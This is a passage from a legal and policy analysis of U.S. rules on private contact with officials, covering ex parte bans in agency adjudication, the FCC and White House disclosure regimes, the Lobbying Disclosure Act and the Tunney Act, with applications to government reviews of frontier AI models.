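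The three members had discussed the case that afternoon. Applewhaite wanted to revoke PATCO's status for one to three years, Henry Frazier wanted to revoke it indefinitely, and the chairman, Ronald Haughton, preferred a suspension. After the dinner, Applewhaite spent more than two weeks looking for a compromise with Haughton, whose position was closer to Shanker's. They failed to agree, and on October 9 Applewhaite decided to vote with Frazier for revocation.

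The court learned about the dinner because Frazier was suspicious. He asked Applewhaite about it the next day and got the mistaken impression that Shanker had threatened Applewhaite's future work as an arbitrator. At Frazier's urging, Applewhaite consulted the agency's solicitor, and they both concluded that nobody had committed a crime. Frazier then went to his own lawyer, who contacted the FBI. The Justice Department told the D.C. Circuit about the investigation the day before the court was due to hear PATCO's appeal.

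The court ordered a hearing into every private approach to the members. John Vittone, an administrative law judge from another agency, ran it for two weeks in March 1982. The hearing also covered two phone calls from the Secretary of Transportation, Andrew Lewis, whose department included the FAA. Lewis told Frazier that he was not calling about the substance of the case, but that there were no serious efforts to settle the strike and that he wanted a quick decision. Frazier answered, "I understand your position perfectly, Mr. Secretary." Lewis also called Applewhaite, who interrupted to say that the FAA would have to ask for a faster schedule in writing. The FAA did so that afternoon. The Authority then shortened one filing period from 25 days to 19, although the FAA had asked for seven.

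The D.C. Circuit found that the dinner had probably broken the ban and that Lewis's calls might have. Shanker argued that he was not an interested person because his only link to the case was a seat on the council of the AFL-CIO, a union federation that had filed arguments in it. The judges pointed out that he led a large public-sector union and had campaigned for PATCO in speeches and newspaper columns. They said Applewhaite should have ended the conversation when it turned to the case, though they did not blame him for having dinner with a friend. They also thought that, to be safe, the members should have treated Lewis's calls as improper and put them on the record.

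None of this made the Authority's decision void. The court held that private contact makes a decision voidable, which means that judges may set it aside but do not have to. They must decide whether the contact "irrevocably tainted" the process and made the result unfair to an innocent party or to the public. The court listed five considerations:

- how serious the contact was
- whether it may have influenced the decision
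- whether the party that made the contact benefited from the decision
- whether the other side did not know what was said and so could not answer it
- whether starting again would be of any use

All five considerations favored leaving the decision alone. Shanker had made no threats or promises. Vittone had found that the dinner did not affect the final vote, and nobody disputed this. PATCO, the side Shanker supported, had lost. Shanker had only repeated an argument that PATCO was making openly, so the FAA had been able to answer it. All three members had testified that they would vote the same way again.

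The finding that the dinner did not change the final vote is unusually well supported, because Applewhaite had stated his position a few hours before the dinner and his final position was much the same. Few cases will allow such a comparison. Still, Vittone acknowledged that the dinner might have affected Applewhaite between September 21 and October 9. If Haughton had accepted a compromise during those 18 days, that temporary effect could have determined the decision.

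### Contact from the White House

*Portland Audubon* concerned a committee of senior officials that can exempt a federal project from the Endangered Species Act. People call it the "God Squad" because it can decide whether a species survives. In May 1992 it voted 5 to 2 to exempt 13 timber sales in Oregon forests where the northern spotted owl lived. An exemption needs five votes, so it would have failed if one member of the majority had voted no.

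Nine days before the decision was published, the Associated Press and Reuters had reported that the White House was pressuring committee members. Environmental groups challenged the exemption, and their lawyer, Victor Sher, gave the court more details from unnamed sources in the administration. According to Sher, President George H. W. Bush's domestic policy adviser, Clayton Yeutter, met with two agency heads on the committee, John Knauss and William Reilly. Knauss voted for the exemption and Reilly voted against it. Sher also said that the White House had commented on drafts of part of the decision on the morning of the vote. The committee neither admitted nor denied any of this in court.

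The Ninth Circuit ruled that the ban covered the President and his staff, rejecting each of the government's arguments that it did not. The government argued that the President, as head of the executive branch, has no special interest in any particular case. The court thought that his position gave him an interest in every case, and that nobody's private call was more likely to sway an official than his. The government also argued that the President was not "outside the agency", because most of the committee's members worked for him. The court rejected this because Congress had given the decision to the committee and had given the President no role in its deliberations.

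The hardest objection was the government's constitutional argument that the President has a duty to supervise his officials and that Congress cannot stop him from talking to them. The court replied that this duty does not extend to privately influencing the outcome of a trial-like case. It also said its ruling was consistent with *Franklin v. Massachusetts*, in which the Supreme Court had refused to treat the President as an "agency". Treating him as one would have let courts review his own decisions for abuse of discretion, while treating him as an interested "person" only stops him from lobbying an agency that has to decide a case on the record.

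One of the three judges, Alfred Goodwin, agreed that the ban covered the officials involved but would not have ruled on the President. Nobody had alleged that Bush personally contacted the committee, and Goodwin thought the question raised "troubling separation of powers problems". His caution seems reasonable, because the majority relied partly on *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision that allowed Congress to protect some agencies from presidential control, and the Supreme Court has since cut that precedent back. A court today might still apply the ban to White House staff but hesitate to apply it to the President. Courts outside the western states do not have to follow the Ninth Circuit's ruling.

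The environmental groups wanted to question witnesses and obtain documents from the White House. The court instead sent the case back to the committee for a hearing like the one in *PATCO*. Its order, *Portland Audubon Soc. v. Oregon Lands Coalition*, gave the committee seven days to start the process of borrowing a judge from a neutral agency and allowed the White House staff named in the allegations to take part.

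On March 31, 2026, the committee exempted oil and gas activities in the Gulf of Mexico, its first exemption in more than 30 years and its first on national security grounds, according to the Congressional Research Service's *ESA “God Squad” Exemption for Gulf Oil and Gas Activities* (2026). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had said that environmental lawsuits threatened energy supplies during the war with Iran, according to PBS's *Trump's Endangered Species Committee exempts oil and gas drilling in the Gulf* (2026). Two weeks after the vote, Defenders of Wildlife filed the fifth lawsuit against the exemption, Stevenson (2026) reports in *Another green group steps into ‘God Squad’ fight*. In a complaint published by the environmental law group Earthjustice, the plaintiffs argue that the exemption rests entirely on a finding Hegseth made on March 13, and that the finding was arbitrary.

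The Gulf exemption shows how a security finding can make the ban on private contact much less useful. The Endangered Species Act lets the Defense Secretary decide the matter for the committee by finding that national security requires an exemption. Anyone who wanted to influence the result would do better to lobby the Secretary before the finding than the committee's members after it, and the Act does not require the Secretary to hold a hearing first. Executive Order 14409 similarly lets the director of the National Security Agency decide, without a hearing on the record, which frontier models it covers.

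### Private contact in informal rulemaking

Section 557(d) does not cover informal rulemaking, but for about 20 years the D.C. Circuit tried to work out whether basic fairness required some limit on private contact there too.

In 1957 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) moved Channel 2 from Springfield, Illinois, to St. Louis, and let a St. Louis station use it temporarily. The D.C. Circuit upheld the move, saying that the FCC had weighed the relevant factors and reached a reasoned decision. Then a House subcommittee took testimony from the station's president, Harry Tenenbaum. According to the D.C. Circuit's opinion in *Sangamon Valley Television Corp. v. United States* (1959), he admitted that he had spoken to the commissioners individually in their offices, taken each of them to lunch at some point, and given each of them a turkey two years in a row. Ten days before the decision,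 and seven weeks after the deadline for comments, he had also sent each commissioner a letter arguing that moving the channel would let it reach 166,700 more homes in Illinois. This figure bore directly on the main objection to the move, which was that Illinois would lose service, but his opponents never saw it. The station's rivals in Springfield had also lobbied commissioners.

The FCC argued that private contact was acceptable because this was rulemaking. The Justice Department disagreed, and so did the court. It reasoned that the FCC was choosing between "conflicting private claims to a valuable privilege", whatever the proceeding was called, and that fairness required it to do so in the open. The court also held that the late letter broke the FCC's own deadline. It threw out the order and told the FCC to hold a hearing on all the private approaches. In the meantime, the FCC could keep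 existing services running. In a later ruling, the D.C. Circuit stressed that it had not ordered an entirely new proceeding.

Eighteen years later, in *Home Box Office, Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission* (1977), the D.C. Circuit extended this reasoning to rules of every kind. The case concerned FCC rules that limited the films and sports events that cable companies could sell to viewers. An outside participant in the case told the court that private contacts had shaped the rules, and the FCC did not offer facts to rebut this. The court said that once an agency has published a proposed rule, its officials should refuse to discuss it privately with interested parties. If they discuss it anyway, they should immediately put any document they received, or a summary of any conversation, in the public file so that others can respond.

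Within months, another group of judges on the same court objected to the *Home Box Office* rule. In *Action for Children's Television v. FCC* (1977), a campaign group had asked for rules on advertising during children's programs. The FCC's chairman met privately with broadcasters, who promised to regulate themselves, and the FCC decided not to make rules. The judges upheld that decision. They refused to apply the *Home Box Office* rule to a case that had begun before it, and said the rule was too broad anyway. They argued that if a court needed to see everything that might have influenced an official, it could also demand a summary of every newspaper editorial the official read. They would have limited the ban on private contact to cases like the fight over Channel 2, in which companies compete for a particular benefit. They also noted that an earlier chairman had met with the campaign group.

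The Supreme Court then removed much of the legal basis for *Home Box Office*. *Vermont Yankee v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1978) concerned a rule on nuclear waste and did not involve private contact, but the Court held that judges generally cannot make agencies follow more procedures in informal rulemaking than Congress has required. Congress had not banned private contact in informal rulemaking, so it became hard for a court to impose a general ban.

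By 1981, the D.C. Circuit accepted private contact even from the President. *Sierra Club v. Costle* (1981), in the Environmental Law Reporter, concerns a rule that limited sulfur pollution from coal-fired power plants. Opponents objected to meetings the Environmental Protection Agency held after the comment period closed, including one with President Jimmy Carter. The court upheld the rule. It did not require the agency to disclose the President's conversation, because the rule still needed enough factual support in the public file to survive review. A commentary from that year on the Cato Institute site presented the opinion as support for the Reagan administration's new system of White House oversight of regulations.

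This test will catch a rule that has no good evidence behind it. It is much less useful when the evidence would support several rules and a private conversation settles which one the agency picks. If the public file would justify a review period of either 30 or 90 days, a court that looks only at the file cannot tell why the agency chose 30.

*Costle* did not weaken the ban in formal cases. When the government cited it in *Portland Audubon*, the Ninth Circuit answered that it helped the other side. The *Costle* court had said that due process might require an agency to record conversations with the President if they concerned the outcome of an adjudication.

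### What a court would require now

The table shows how a court would probably treat private contact today if no other statute or agency rule added to the APA.

| Proceeding | Private contact on the merits | Likely response from a court |
|---|---|---|
| Formal adjudication or formal rulemaking | Forbidden for outsiders, including other government officials | Require disclosure, perhaps after a special hearing; set the decision aside if the contact tainted it irrevocably |
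| Informal rulemaking on general policy | Allowed | Check that the public file supports the rule |
| Informal rulemaking that chooses between rivals for a particular benefit | Probably forbidden as a matter of due process | Reopen the proceeding, as in *Sangamon Valley* |
| Informal adjudication | No APA ban | Check for a breach of due process or of the agency's own rules |

A review of a frontier model would seldom resemble the fight over Channel 2, because the government can approve more than one model, while only one station can broadcast on a channel in a given area. The choice of trusted partners under Executive Order 14409 is somewhat closer, since early access to a powerful model is valuable and companies may compete for it. The comparison would be strongest if the government limited the number of partners. A challenger would still need a court with power to hear the case, and Congress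 has removed APA review for export controls.

### How violations come to light

Section 557(d) depends on officials to report their own improper contacts. In *PATCO*, the members did not put the dinner or Secretary Lewis's calls on the public record. The solicitor had told Frazier that the first call did not break the rules, and nobody seems to have considered a memorandum about the dinner. The public learned of both because Frazier distrusted a colleague and his lawyer went to the FBI. In *Portland Audubon*, people inside the administration talked to reporters and to Sher. Tenenbaum's letters became public only because Congress was investigating the FCC.

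The D.C. Circuit approved the Channel 2 order before the testimony came out, and was right to do so on the evidence it had. In *Portland Audubon*, the Ninth Circuit treated an incomplete administrative record as a legal problem in itself and held that improper private contacts belong in that record.

Challengers who do learn of a contact may learn too late. In *American Petroleum Institute v. Costle*, the D.C. Circuit would not consider a complaint about White House contacts because, it said, the challengers had not met the Clean Air Act's requirement to raise it with the agency in time. Judge Patricia Wald dissented in part because of this refusal, pointing out that the agency itself had not made that argument. The Ninth Circuit was more lenient in *Portland Audubon*, where the press reports had appeared only days before the decision and the committee's rules did not seem to allow a further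 objection.

The amount of proof a challenger needs also matters. Sher had newspaper stories and anonymous sources, and could not show what anyone had said. The Ninth Circuit found this enough for a hearing because the government had not filed sworn denials. A stricter court could have made secret contacts impossible to investigate, since usually only the people who took part can prove them.

### Why decisions survive

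Of the decisions described here, the Channel 2 order is the only one the D.C. Circuit threw out because of private contact. The *PATCO* decision survived, and the hearings ordered in other cases were meant to establish the facts before anyone chose a remedy. These cases are too few to show how often courts void decisions, especially since nobody can count the contacts that remain secret. But the *PATCO* test makes it difficult to void a decision, because a challenger has to expose the contact and then persuade judges that it mattered.

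Officials' own testimony can decide whether a private conversation affected their decision. The D.C. Circuit presumes that officials act in good faith and can ignore what they should not have heard, unless there is strong evidence otherwise. The Ninth Circuit put more of the burden on the government, saying that once a challenger shows something improper in the process, the agency must show that it was harmless. The difference could decide a close case, because an official may sincerely but wrongly believe that a conversation had no effect on him, and it is hard for an opponent to prove whether it did.

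There are good reasons not to void every decision after a forbidden contact. A new proceeding takes time and money, and the delay may hurt people who did nothing wrong. Automatic voiding would also reward sabotage. In *PATCO*, the union's own sympathizer made the improper contact. If that had been enough to void the decision, any party that expected to lose could have had a friend phone a decision-maker. Under such a rule, a developer could undo a restriction on a dangerous model the same way.

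The ban does little to deter people who are not parties. Shanker lost nothing in the case, although he had to testify about the dinner and the court criticized him by name. Applewhaite went through an FBI interview and a two-week hearing, which may worry other officials more than the statute does. But these consequences followed because his colleague Frazier mistakenly believed there had been a threat. If Frazier had understood the conversation correctly, he might never have called his lawyer.

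A private claim about a frontier model's safety could do more damage than Shanker's remarks did, because he offered an opinion that everyone in the case had already heard. A competitor who privately calls officials to say that a jailbreak works in 14 of 20 attempts is acting more like Tenenbaum, who gave the commissioners a specific figure that nobody else could check. If the developer never hears the number and the competitor gains from the decision, most of the *PATCO* considerations would favor setting that decision aside, but the developer would still have to find out about the call.

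## Rules that permit private contact but require disclosure

A law can allow private contact but require someone to disclose it. A developer who learns within days what a competitor told officials may still have time to respond before the officials decide.

Four sets of federal rules permit private contact with officials but require disclosure. The FCC's rules cover most of its rulemaking. The White House keeps a public log of outside meetings about regulations it is reviewing. The Lobbying Disclosure Act requires regular reports on paid lobbying. The Tunney Act requires a company that settles a civil antitrust case with the government to describe its contacts with officials.

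| Regime | Who reports | What they report | Deadline | Who checks | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCC rule | The outsider who made the contact | Everyone present, with a summary of the data and arguments | Two business days, or less near a vote | FCC staff | Cases with one party; classified matters |
| White House log | The office that reviews regulations | Dates, names, subject and documents | No fixed deadline for the log | No regular outside check | Contacts with other White House offices |
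| Lobbying Disclosure Act | Lobbying firms and organizations with their own lobbyists | Issues, agencies, lobbyists' names and money | 20 days after each quarter | Officers of Congress, then federal prosecutors | Executives who lobby only occasionally |
| Tunney Act | The settling company | Contacts with any federal official relevant to the settlement | 10 days after filing the settlement | A federal judge | Talks between the company's lawyers in the case and the Justice Department |

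### The case against a total ban

The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS) has opposed a general ban on private contact in informal rulemaking since 1977. It adopted Recommendation 77-3 a few months after the *Home Box Office* decision, in which the court had told officials to refuse such contact once a proposed rule was published. ACUS thought a ban would cut agencies off from useful information and make their procedures too rigid. It advised them to put written communications on the merits promptly in a public file. For conversations, it only asked agencies to experiment with measures such as written summaries or public meetings.

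Recommendation 2014-4 advises agencies not to restrict private contact before they publish a proposal, when officials are still working out what to propose. After publication, agencies should still accept private contact but disclose its substance. If someone brings significant new information after the comment period has closed, the agency should consider reopening it so that others can respond. ACUS also wants each agency to publish its policy, so that people without experienced lawyers know what they may do.

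A ban starting at publication would stop private conversations just when the agency knows enough to ask good questions. ACUS also recognized that people want to feel that officials have heard them, and filling in a website form may not give them that feeling.

Both recommendations concern general rules. When a decision is about one company's model, disclosure can protect that company only if it comes before the decision and includes what the other side claimed. A note that a competitor "discussed safety" would not be enough.

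### The FCC's permit-but-disclose rule

The FCC has the most detailed rule of the four. The agency explained in a 2011 order that it divides its proceedings into three classes. In exempt proceedings, such as an inquiry that gathers information before the agency proposes anything, people may talk to officials without restriction. In restricted proceedings, they may not contact officials privately. In permit-but-disclose proceedings, they may do so if they report the contact.

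Under *Restricted proceedings* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, a proceeding is restricted unless the FCC has listed it in another class or decides otherwise. According to the FCC's *When are Ex Parte Presentations Allowed?*, anyone arguing a restricted case must generally send written material to every party and give them all a chance to attend any meeting.

The eCFR's *Permit-but-disclose proceedings* currently lists most informal rulemaking and applications to operate satellites. It leaves out rulemaking that allots a broadcast channel, the kind of case in which a St. Louis station owner once lobbied the commissioners over lunch.

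Anyone who argues the merits to FCC decision-makers in a private meeting or call must file a memorandum that names everyone who took part and summarizes all the data and arguments. The summary generally takes more than one or two sentences. Instead of summarizing points made in earlier filings, the filer can cite the page or paragraph where they appear. Any document shown to officials counts as a written presentation and must also be filed. The filer can ask the FCC to withhold confidential parts but must submit a redacted version for the public.

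The memorandum is due within two business days. If a satellite company's lawyer meets a commissioner on a Friday, the company normally has until the end of Tuesday to file. The FCC then lists new filings in a public notice, generally at least twice a week. The officials who attended also get a copy, so they can spot omissions. FCC staff can ask the filer to correct the memorandum, and they should report substantial or repeated violations to the agency's General Counsel.

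The deadlines get shorter as a vote approaches. The FCC publishes the agenda about a week before a public meeting, and the next day a quiet period begins, called the Sunshine period after the 1976 open-government law. Outsiders then generally may not argue to the agency about anything on the agenda. The ban covers both open and private presentations, according to an FCC order in the Federal Register (1997). Without it, a company could save its most questionable claim for the night before the vote. If an exception allows a contact, the person must report it the same day and identify the exception, and opponents have until the end of the next business day to reply.

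Disclosure seems to take fairly little time. In a Federal Register notice, the FCC estimated that 11,500 people and organizations submit 34,500 of these filings a year and spend 45 minutes on each. That comes to 25,875 hours, roughly a year's work for 12 full-time employees. The estimate does not include the time opponents spend reading the filings.

### What the FCC rule leaves out

If a permit-but-disclose proceeding has only one party, that party and the FCC can talk without disclosing anything. This makes sense when nobody else has a stake in the outcome. But a similar exception in a review of a frontier model could hide most of the important conversations, since the developer might be the only formal party. Competitors, customers and outside safety researchers would also have a stake in the outcome but might have no way to become parties.

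The FCC requires disclosure of contacts from Congress and other federal agencies only if they are "of substantial significance and clearly intended to affect the ultimate decision". The FCC's own staff write the summaries of these contacts. A company can therefore ask a senator or a White House adviser to pass on its argument, and the file may list only the official who made the call. If staff decide that the call was not significant, the file may not mention it at all.

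eCFR's *Exempt ex parte presentations and proceedings* exempts other contacts from both the disclosure duty and the quiet period. The exemptions cover emergencies that endanger life or threaten substantial loss of property, although FCC staff must still promptly put a summary of an emergency contact in the record. They also cover military and foreign affairs functions and classified information. Much of what officials hear about a model's hacking capabilities could fall into one of these categories. The emergency rule is the better one to copy for AI, because it lets people warn officials at once and still leaves a written record.

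### Early tips and thin summaries at the FCC

*Telecommunications* (2007), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), examined how the FCC made rules. Auditors studied the files of four completed rulemakings and interviewed regular participants. They found no prohibited contact during the quiet period, but the bigger problem was that some people knew when to lobby before it began.

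At the time, the FCC's chairman circulated a list of planned votes inside the agency three weeks before each public meeting. The public saw the agenda only one week before, when the quiet period was about to start. Nine of the 12 stakeholders GAO asked said FCC staff told them about planned votes well before the public found out, though FCC rules prohibited staff from sharing this information. One large organization said staff phoned it with the news. The other three stakeholders could not find out in time. Those without early access generally represented consumer and public-interest groups.

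Someone with a tip therefore had about two weeks to meet commissioners when they were paying most attention to the issue. FCC officials told GAO that "timing is everything". A company could act on the tip and still report every meeting correctly, because the disclosure rule did not require it to say how it knew when to come.

Most of the summaries in the four files met the FCC's requirements, but some were useless to an outsider. One filing in a case about cable boxes omitted which organization had attended the meeting and what it had discussed. Another mentioned new findings from a research report without attaching the report. In three of the four cases, some filings only referred readers to earlier comments. Several experienced participants did not mind, since they already knew each other's arguments. A few others said they lacked the time or staff to look everything up.

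The quiet period does not normally apply when commissioners vote by circulation, which means approving a document electronically without a meeting. GAO counted 240 substantive FCC rules published from 2002 through 2006. Based on the adoption dates, commissioners apparently adopted 139 of them by circulation.

The FCC has since fixed some of this. It began publishing a list of items on circulation in December 2007, according to the Benton Institute's *FCC Publishes List of Items on Circulation* (2007). In 2011 it began requiring a memorandum for every private oral presentation, even one that only repeats old arguments, and exact references to earlier filings. Since 2017 it has generally published drafts three weeks before the public meeting at which commissioners will consider them, which makes a tip about the agenda much less valuable. GAO's findings are therefore poor evidence of how the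 FCC works today, but they still suggest that a disclosure rule needs a public timetable. Without one, well-connected people will still know when a private meeting matters most.

### The White House meeting log

Before a federal agency publishes a significant regulation, it usually has to send a draft to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), a small office in the White House budget agency. OIRA can ask for changes or send the draft back. Executive Order 12866, which President Bill Clinton signed in 1993, governs these reviews, and section 6(b)(4) sets the rules for contact with outsiders.

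Only OIRA's administrator or a chosen deputy may take calls and meetings that outsiders request about a draft under review. OIRA must invite the agency that wrote the draft to any such meeting. Within 10 working days, it must send the agency any written material it received from outsiders and the names of the people it spoke to. It must also keep a public log of the date, participants and subject of each substantive conversation. The log is now on a government website, where readers can look up a regulation to see who asked for a meeting, who attended and which documents they brought.

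OIRA's system is stronger than the FCC's in one respect, because an official keeps the record and the visitor cannot leave a meeting out. But it gives much less information about each conversation, since the order requires OIRA to record the subject, not a summary of the arguments. If a developer's chief scientist tells OIRA that a proposed test gives false alarms 30 percent of the time, the log might show only that the company discussed the testing rule. Others would see the number only if the scientist left a document containing it.

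In the White House, the duty to keep a log applies only to OIRA's staff. If a company speaks to the National Economic Council, the Office of the National Cyber Director or the President about the same regulation, section 6(b)(4) does not require anyone to log the conversation. The log must note when someone formally asks the President or Vice President to settle a dispute over a draft, but not which companies talked to either of them about the dispute. This rule would not have covered the calls that preceded the canceled signing in May 2026, even if they had concerned an ordinary regulation.

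GAO tested this system in 2003 by looking at 85 draft rules from health, safety and environmental agencies that OIRA had changed or returned, or that the agencies had withdrawn during review. OIRA had significantly affected 25 of them. Outside parties had contacted OIRA about 11 of those 25, and in seven cases OIRA recommended at least some of what they wanted. GAO could not determine whether the contacts had influenced OIRA, which may have reached the same view independently.

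GAO also found that OIRA sometimes had its greatest effect in informal talks before an agency submitted its draft. OIRA did not think the disclosure rules applied at that stage, and GAO recommended extending them to cover it. In 2009, GAO reported that OIRA's reviews had led to changes in 10 of the 12 rules GAO studied, and that agencies did not document the changes consistently.

In February 2025, President Trump extended the reviews to independent agencies, including the FCC. Executive Order 14215 requires these agencies to submit their significant regulations to OIRA, except those on the Federal Reserve's monetary policy, so the log should now cover outside contact with OIRA about an FCC rule. But the order also requires the heads of these agencies to consult regularly with other White House offices, including the National Economic Council, and those offices keep no such log.

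A company seeking a change to an FCC rule can therefore choose how much to reveal by choosing whom to lobby. If it meets a commissioner, it must file a summary within two business days. If it meets OIRA, its name goes in the log. If it persuades an adviser at the National Economic Council, and the adviser phones the FCC, the company's name may never be disclosed.

These reviews could matter for AI if the government wrote general rules. A regulation on exports of commercial AI models would normally go to OIRA, because the 1993 order exempts most military and foreign affairs regulations from review, but not regulations on exports of non-defense goods and services. The June letter to Anthropic was an order to one company, so OIRA did not have to review it or log any contact about it.

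### One phone call under the Lobbying Disclosure Act

The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 covers lobbying of Congress and the executive branch, whether or not an agency has opened a formal proceeding. However, the most important private calls about frontier models can easily fall outside it.

Suppose the chief executive of an AI company phones the Commerce Secretary and asks the department to restrict a competitor's model. She spends three hours preparing and half an hour on the call. The call is a lobbying contact because the Secretary is a "covered" official and the call is about how the government carries out its policies, but it does not make the chief executive a lobbyist.

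GAO's *2025 Lobbying Disclosure* (2026) defines a lobbyist as someone who makes more than one lobbying contact for a client and spends at least 20 percent of their working time for that client on lobbying over three months. Preparation and research for the contacts count toward the 20 percent. The chief executive made one call, so she does not meet the first condition.

Even if she made the same call every week, she would not meet the second condition. At 50 hours a week, she works 650 hours in a 13-week quarter, and she would have to spend 130 of them, or 20 percent, on lobbying. Thirteen calls with preparation take 45.5 hours, or 7 percent of her time.

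The chief executive's company probably has to file a report anyway. A company with its own lobbyists must register if it expects to spend more than $16,000 on lobbying in a quarter, and most large AI developers spend far more. The report lists the company's lobbyists, the issues they worked on, and the agencies and houses of Congress they contacted, but it does not have to include her name. The Commerce Department would appear only if one of the company's lobbyists had also contacted it. Her few hours might add a little to the company's total lobbying expenses, which it rounds to the nearest $10,000.

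The report would show only slightly more if a registered lobbyist had made the call. It would name the lobbyist and the Commerce Department and include a short description such as "export controls on AI models". The company would not have to name the Secretary, give the date of the call, or disclose that it had asked for action against a competitor.

A report under the Act would also come too late, because companies have 20 days after each quarter ends to file. Amazon's chief executive raised the jailbreak in Fable 5 with officials on June 11, 2026. If the Act had required Amazon to report that call, the report would have been due on July 20, almost three weeks after the government lifted its controls.

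Lobbyists' contacts with technical staff can go undisclosed. The executive branch officials covered by the Act are mainly White House staff, senior political appointees, their confidential and policy aides, and generals and admirals. A career scientist who tests models at CAISI would usually not be covered, so a lobbyist could spend hours telling that scientist how to interpret a test without making a lobbying contact. The Act also excludes written answers to an official's request for specific information. Both limits protect ordinary technical consultation, but they also exempt attempts to influence the evidence a senior official will rely on.

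### Compliance and enforcement

The Secretary of the Senate and the Clerk of the House collect the reports. They refer a lobbyist to the U.S. Attorney's Office in Washington if the lobbyist does not file and then fails to respond properly within 60 days of a warning. GAO audits a sample of reports each year.

For its 2026 audit, GAO interviewed the lobbyists responsible for 101 quarterly reports and asked for documents to support what they had written. It estimated the following rates for all quarterly reports with at least $5,000 in income or expenses:

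| Item in the report | Share with documents to support it fully |
|---|---|
| Income or expenses | 94% |
| Issues | 87% |
| Lobbying of the Senate | 84% |
| Lobbying of the House | 82% |
| Federal agencies lobbied | 81% |
| Names of lobbyists | 80% |

The estimates have margins of error of up to 10 percentage points, or 14 for federal agencies. A missing document does not prove that a report was wrong, because the law does not require lobbyists to keep records. Some reports did contain errors, and lobbyists amended nine of the 101 after GAO contacted them. GAO also estimated that 22 percent of reports may not have properly disclosed a lobbyist's former senior government job. Seven percent of the separate reports on political contributions left out at least one contribution.

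These results are fairly good for people who register. They cannot show how many people should have registered but did not, because Congress does not require GAO to look for them. GAO also did not have to check whether the reports covered all of a company's lobbying. The chief executive in the example would have broken no rule, so her case would not lower any of the percentages.

Enforcement is weak when lobbyists do not file. By December 2025, the U.S. Attorney's Office had received 12,391 referrals for reports due over the previous ten years, and the lobbyists had since filed in about 46 percent of the cases. This total overstates the problem because it includes many reports on political contributions by individuals who had changed jobs. But the record for quarterly lobbying reports was no better a year earlier. GAO's *2024 Lobbying Disclosure* (2025) counted 3,566 referrals for missing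 quarterly reports from 2015 through 2024, and about 63 percent remained unresolved.

A violation can lead to a civil penalty of up to $200,000 or, in a criminal case, up to five years in prison. Officials who spoke to GAO reported no civil or criminal enforcement actions in 2025. They said they had enough resources, with one full-time coordinator, three part-time paralegals, and lawyers available when needed. They mostly send emails and letters and make phone calls, and in 2025 they began emailing late filers automatically. This may be a sensible way to collect overdue forms, but it gives a company little reason to fear prosecution for hiding a contact.

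### What AI companies report spending

OpenAI and Anthropic each reported spending about $3 million on federal lobbying in 2025, the last full year of filings. OpenAI had reported $1.76 million for 2024, and Anthropic $720,000. Meta reported about $26 million for 2025, but it also lobbies on many subjects that have little to do with frontier models, such as social media and privacy.

The totals show that AI developers are paying much more attention to Washington, but not how much a company spent trying to influence any particular decision. A company can list chip exports, copyright, energy and model testing in one report without dividing the money among them, and it can mention an executive order without saying whether it wanted the order stronger or weaker. Someone who read every filing for the second quarter of 2026 could probably work out which companies had lobbied on AI security, but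 could not identify the five unnamed companies that reportedly called officials about Fable 5.

Spending is also a poor measure of influence. One call from a chief executive whom the President knows personally costs almost nothing, while a year of meetings with junior congressional staff can cost a company hundreds of thousands of dollars. Spending totals generally leave out advertising aimed at the public and donations to campaign groups.

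### The Tunney Act and the HPE-Juniper settlement

Congress passed the Tunney Act in 1974 because of a suspicious merger settlement. In 1971, the Nixon administration had let the conglomerate ITT buy an insurance company on condition that it sell some smaller businesses. Allegations later emerged that ITT had offered to help pay for the 1972 Republican convention in exchange for the deal.

The Act applies when the Justice Department wants a court to approve a settlement in a civil antitrust case. The department has to publish the terms, invite comments for 60 days and describe the alternatives it considered. A judge then decides whether the settlement is in the public interest.

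Section 16(g) also requires the company to describe every communication "concerning or relevant to" the settlement made on its behalf to any federal official. The description is due within 10 days of the settlement's filing, and the company must later certify that it is complete. The only exception is for contacts that the company's lawyers in the case, acting alone, have with the Justice Department. This requirement is much broader than the other three regimes. It covers chief executives as well as lobbyists, and contacts with the White House or an intelligence agency as well as with the department that makes the decision.

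In January 2025 the Justice Department sued to stop Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) from buying Juniper Networks for $14 billion. The two companies were the second- and third-largest American suppliers of wireless networks for large organizations. *Order Granting Motion for Entry of Final Judgment* (2026), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest account of what followed. It relies largely on evidence that a group of states collected and that HPE and the department did not seriously dispute.

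HPE hired three people with connections to the administration. William Levi had helped choose candidates for senior jobs at the Justice Department. Mike Davis was a longtime friend of Gail Slater, who became head of the department's Antitrust Division. Arthur Schwartz reportedly had ties to the Vice President and the director of the CIA.

The division's lawyers wanted HPE to sell the Juniper business that competed with its own, and HPE refused. At a meeting on June 5, 2025, Slater said she no longer wanted to deal with HPE's lobbyists. Her deputy, Roger Alford, testified that he told each person there "No more lobbyists. I'm serious" after the meeting.

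HPE then appealed to Slater's superiors. Levi and an HPE executive met the department's chief of staff, Chad Mizelle, on June 18. Mizelle passed the talks to another senior official, Stanley Woodward, and the two sides filed a settlement on June 27, less than two weeks before the trial was due to start. HPE agreed to license some of Juniper's software and to sell its Instant On business, which had about 0.1 percent of the market, according to an expert for the states. The division's staff appear to have played no part in the talks after June 10, although the government says Woodward discussed the matter with the division.

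### HPE's incomplete disclosure

On July 7 HPE and Juniper filed the description that section 16(g) requires. It listed five dates on which HPE's representatives, including Levi and Davis, had met Justice Department officials. The companies' lawyers certified that, to the best of their clients' knowledge, there had been no other contacts except those covered by the exception for lawyers in the case.

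News reports soon suggested otherwise. The department also fired Alford and another deputy, William Rinner, for what it called insubordination. Alford began to criticize the deal in public, and he testified that he had been told his firing was punishment for objecting to the settlement. In November 2025 the judge, Casey Pitts, let 12 states and the District of Columbia join the case, and they spent almost three months collecting documents and questioning witnesses.

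They found that Schwartz had spoken about the case to Mizelle and Woodward, and that HPE had not listed him. On May 21 he and an HPE executive had met the deputy director of the CIA and then a senior Defense Department official. HPE had also talked to the National Security Agency's chief information officer and to people connected with the National Security Council. HPE argued that it did not have to report the national security contacts because they were not "about the settlement". Pitts rejected this because the Act covers anything relevant to the settlement, and HPE had been using national security to argue for the merger.

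The government had also broken the Act. It told the public that its only alternative to the settlement was a trial, but it had considered requiring HPE to sell a much larger business, and HPE had offered to hold its prices for a year and invest in the United States.

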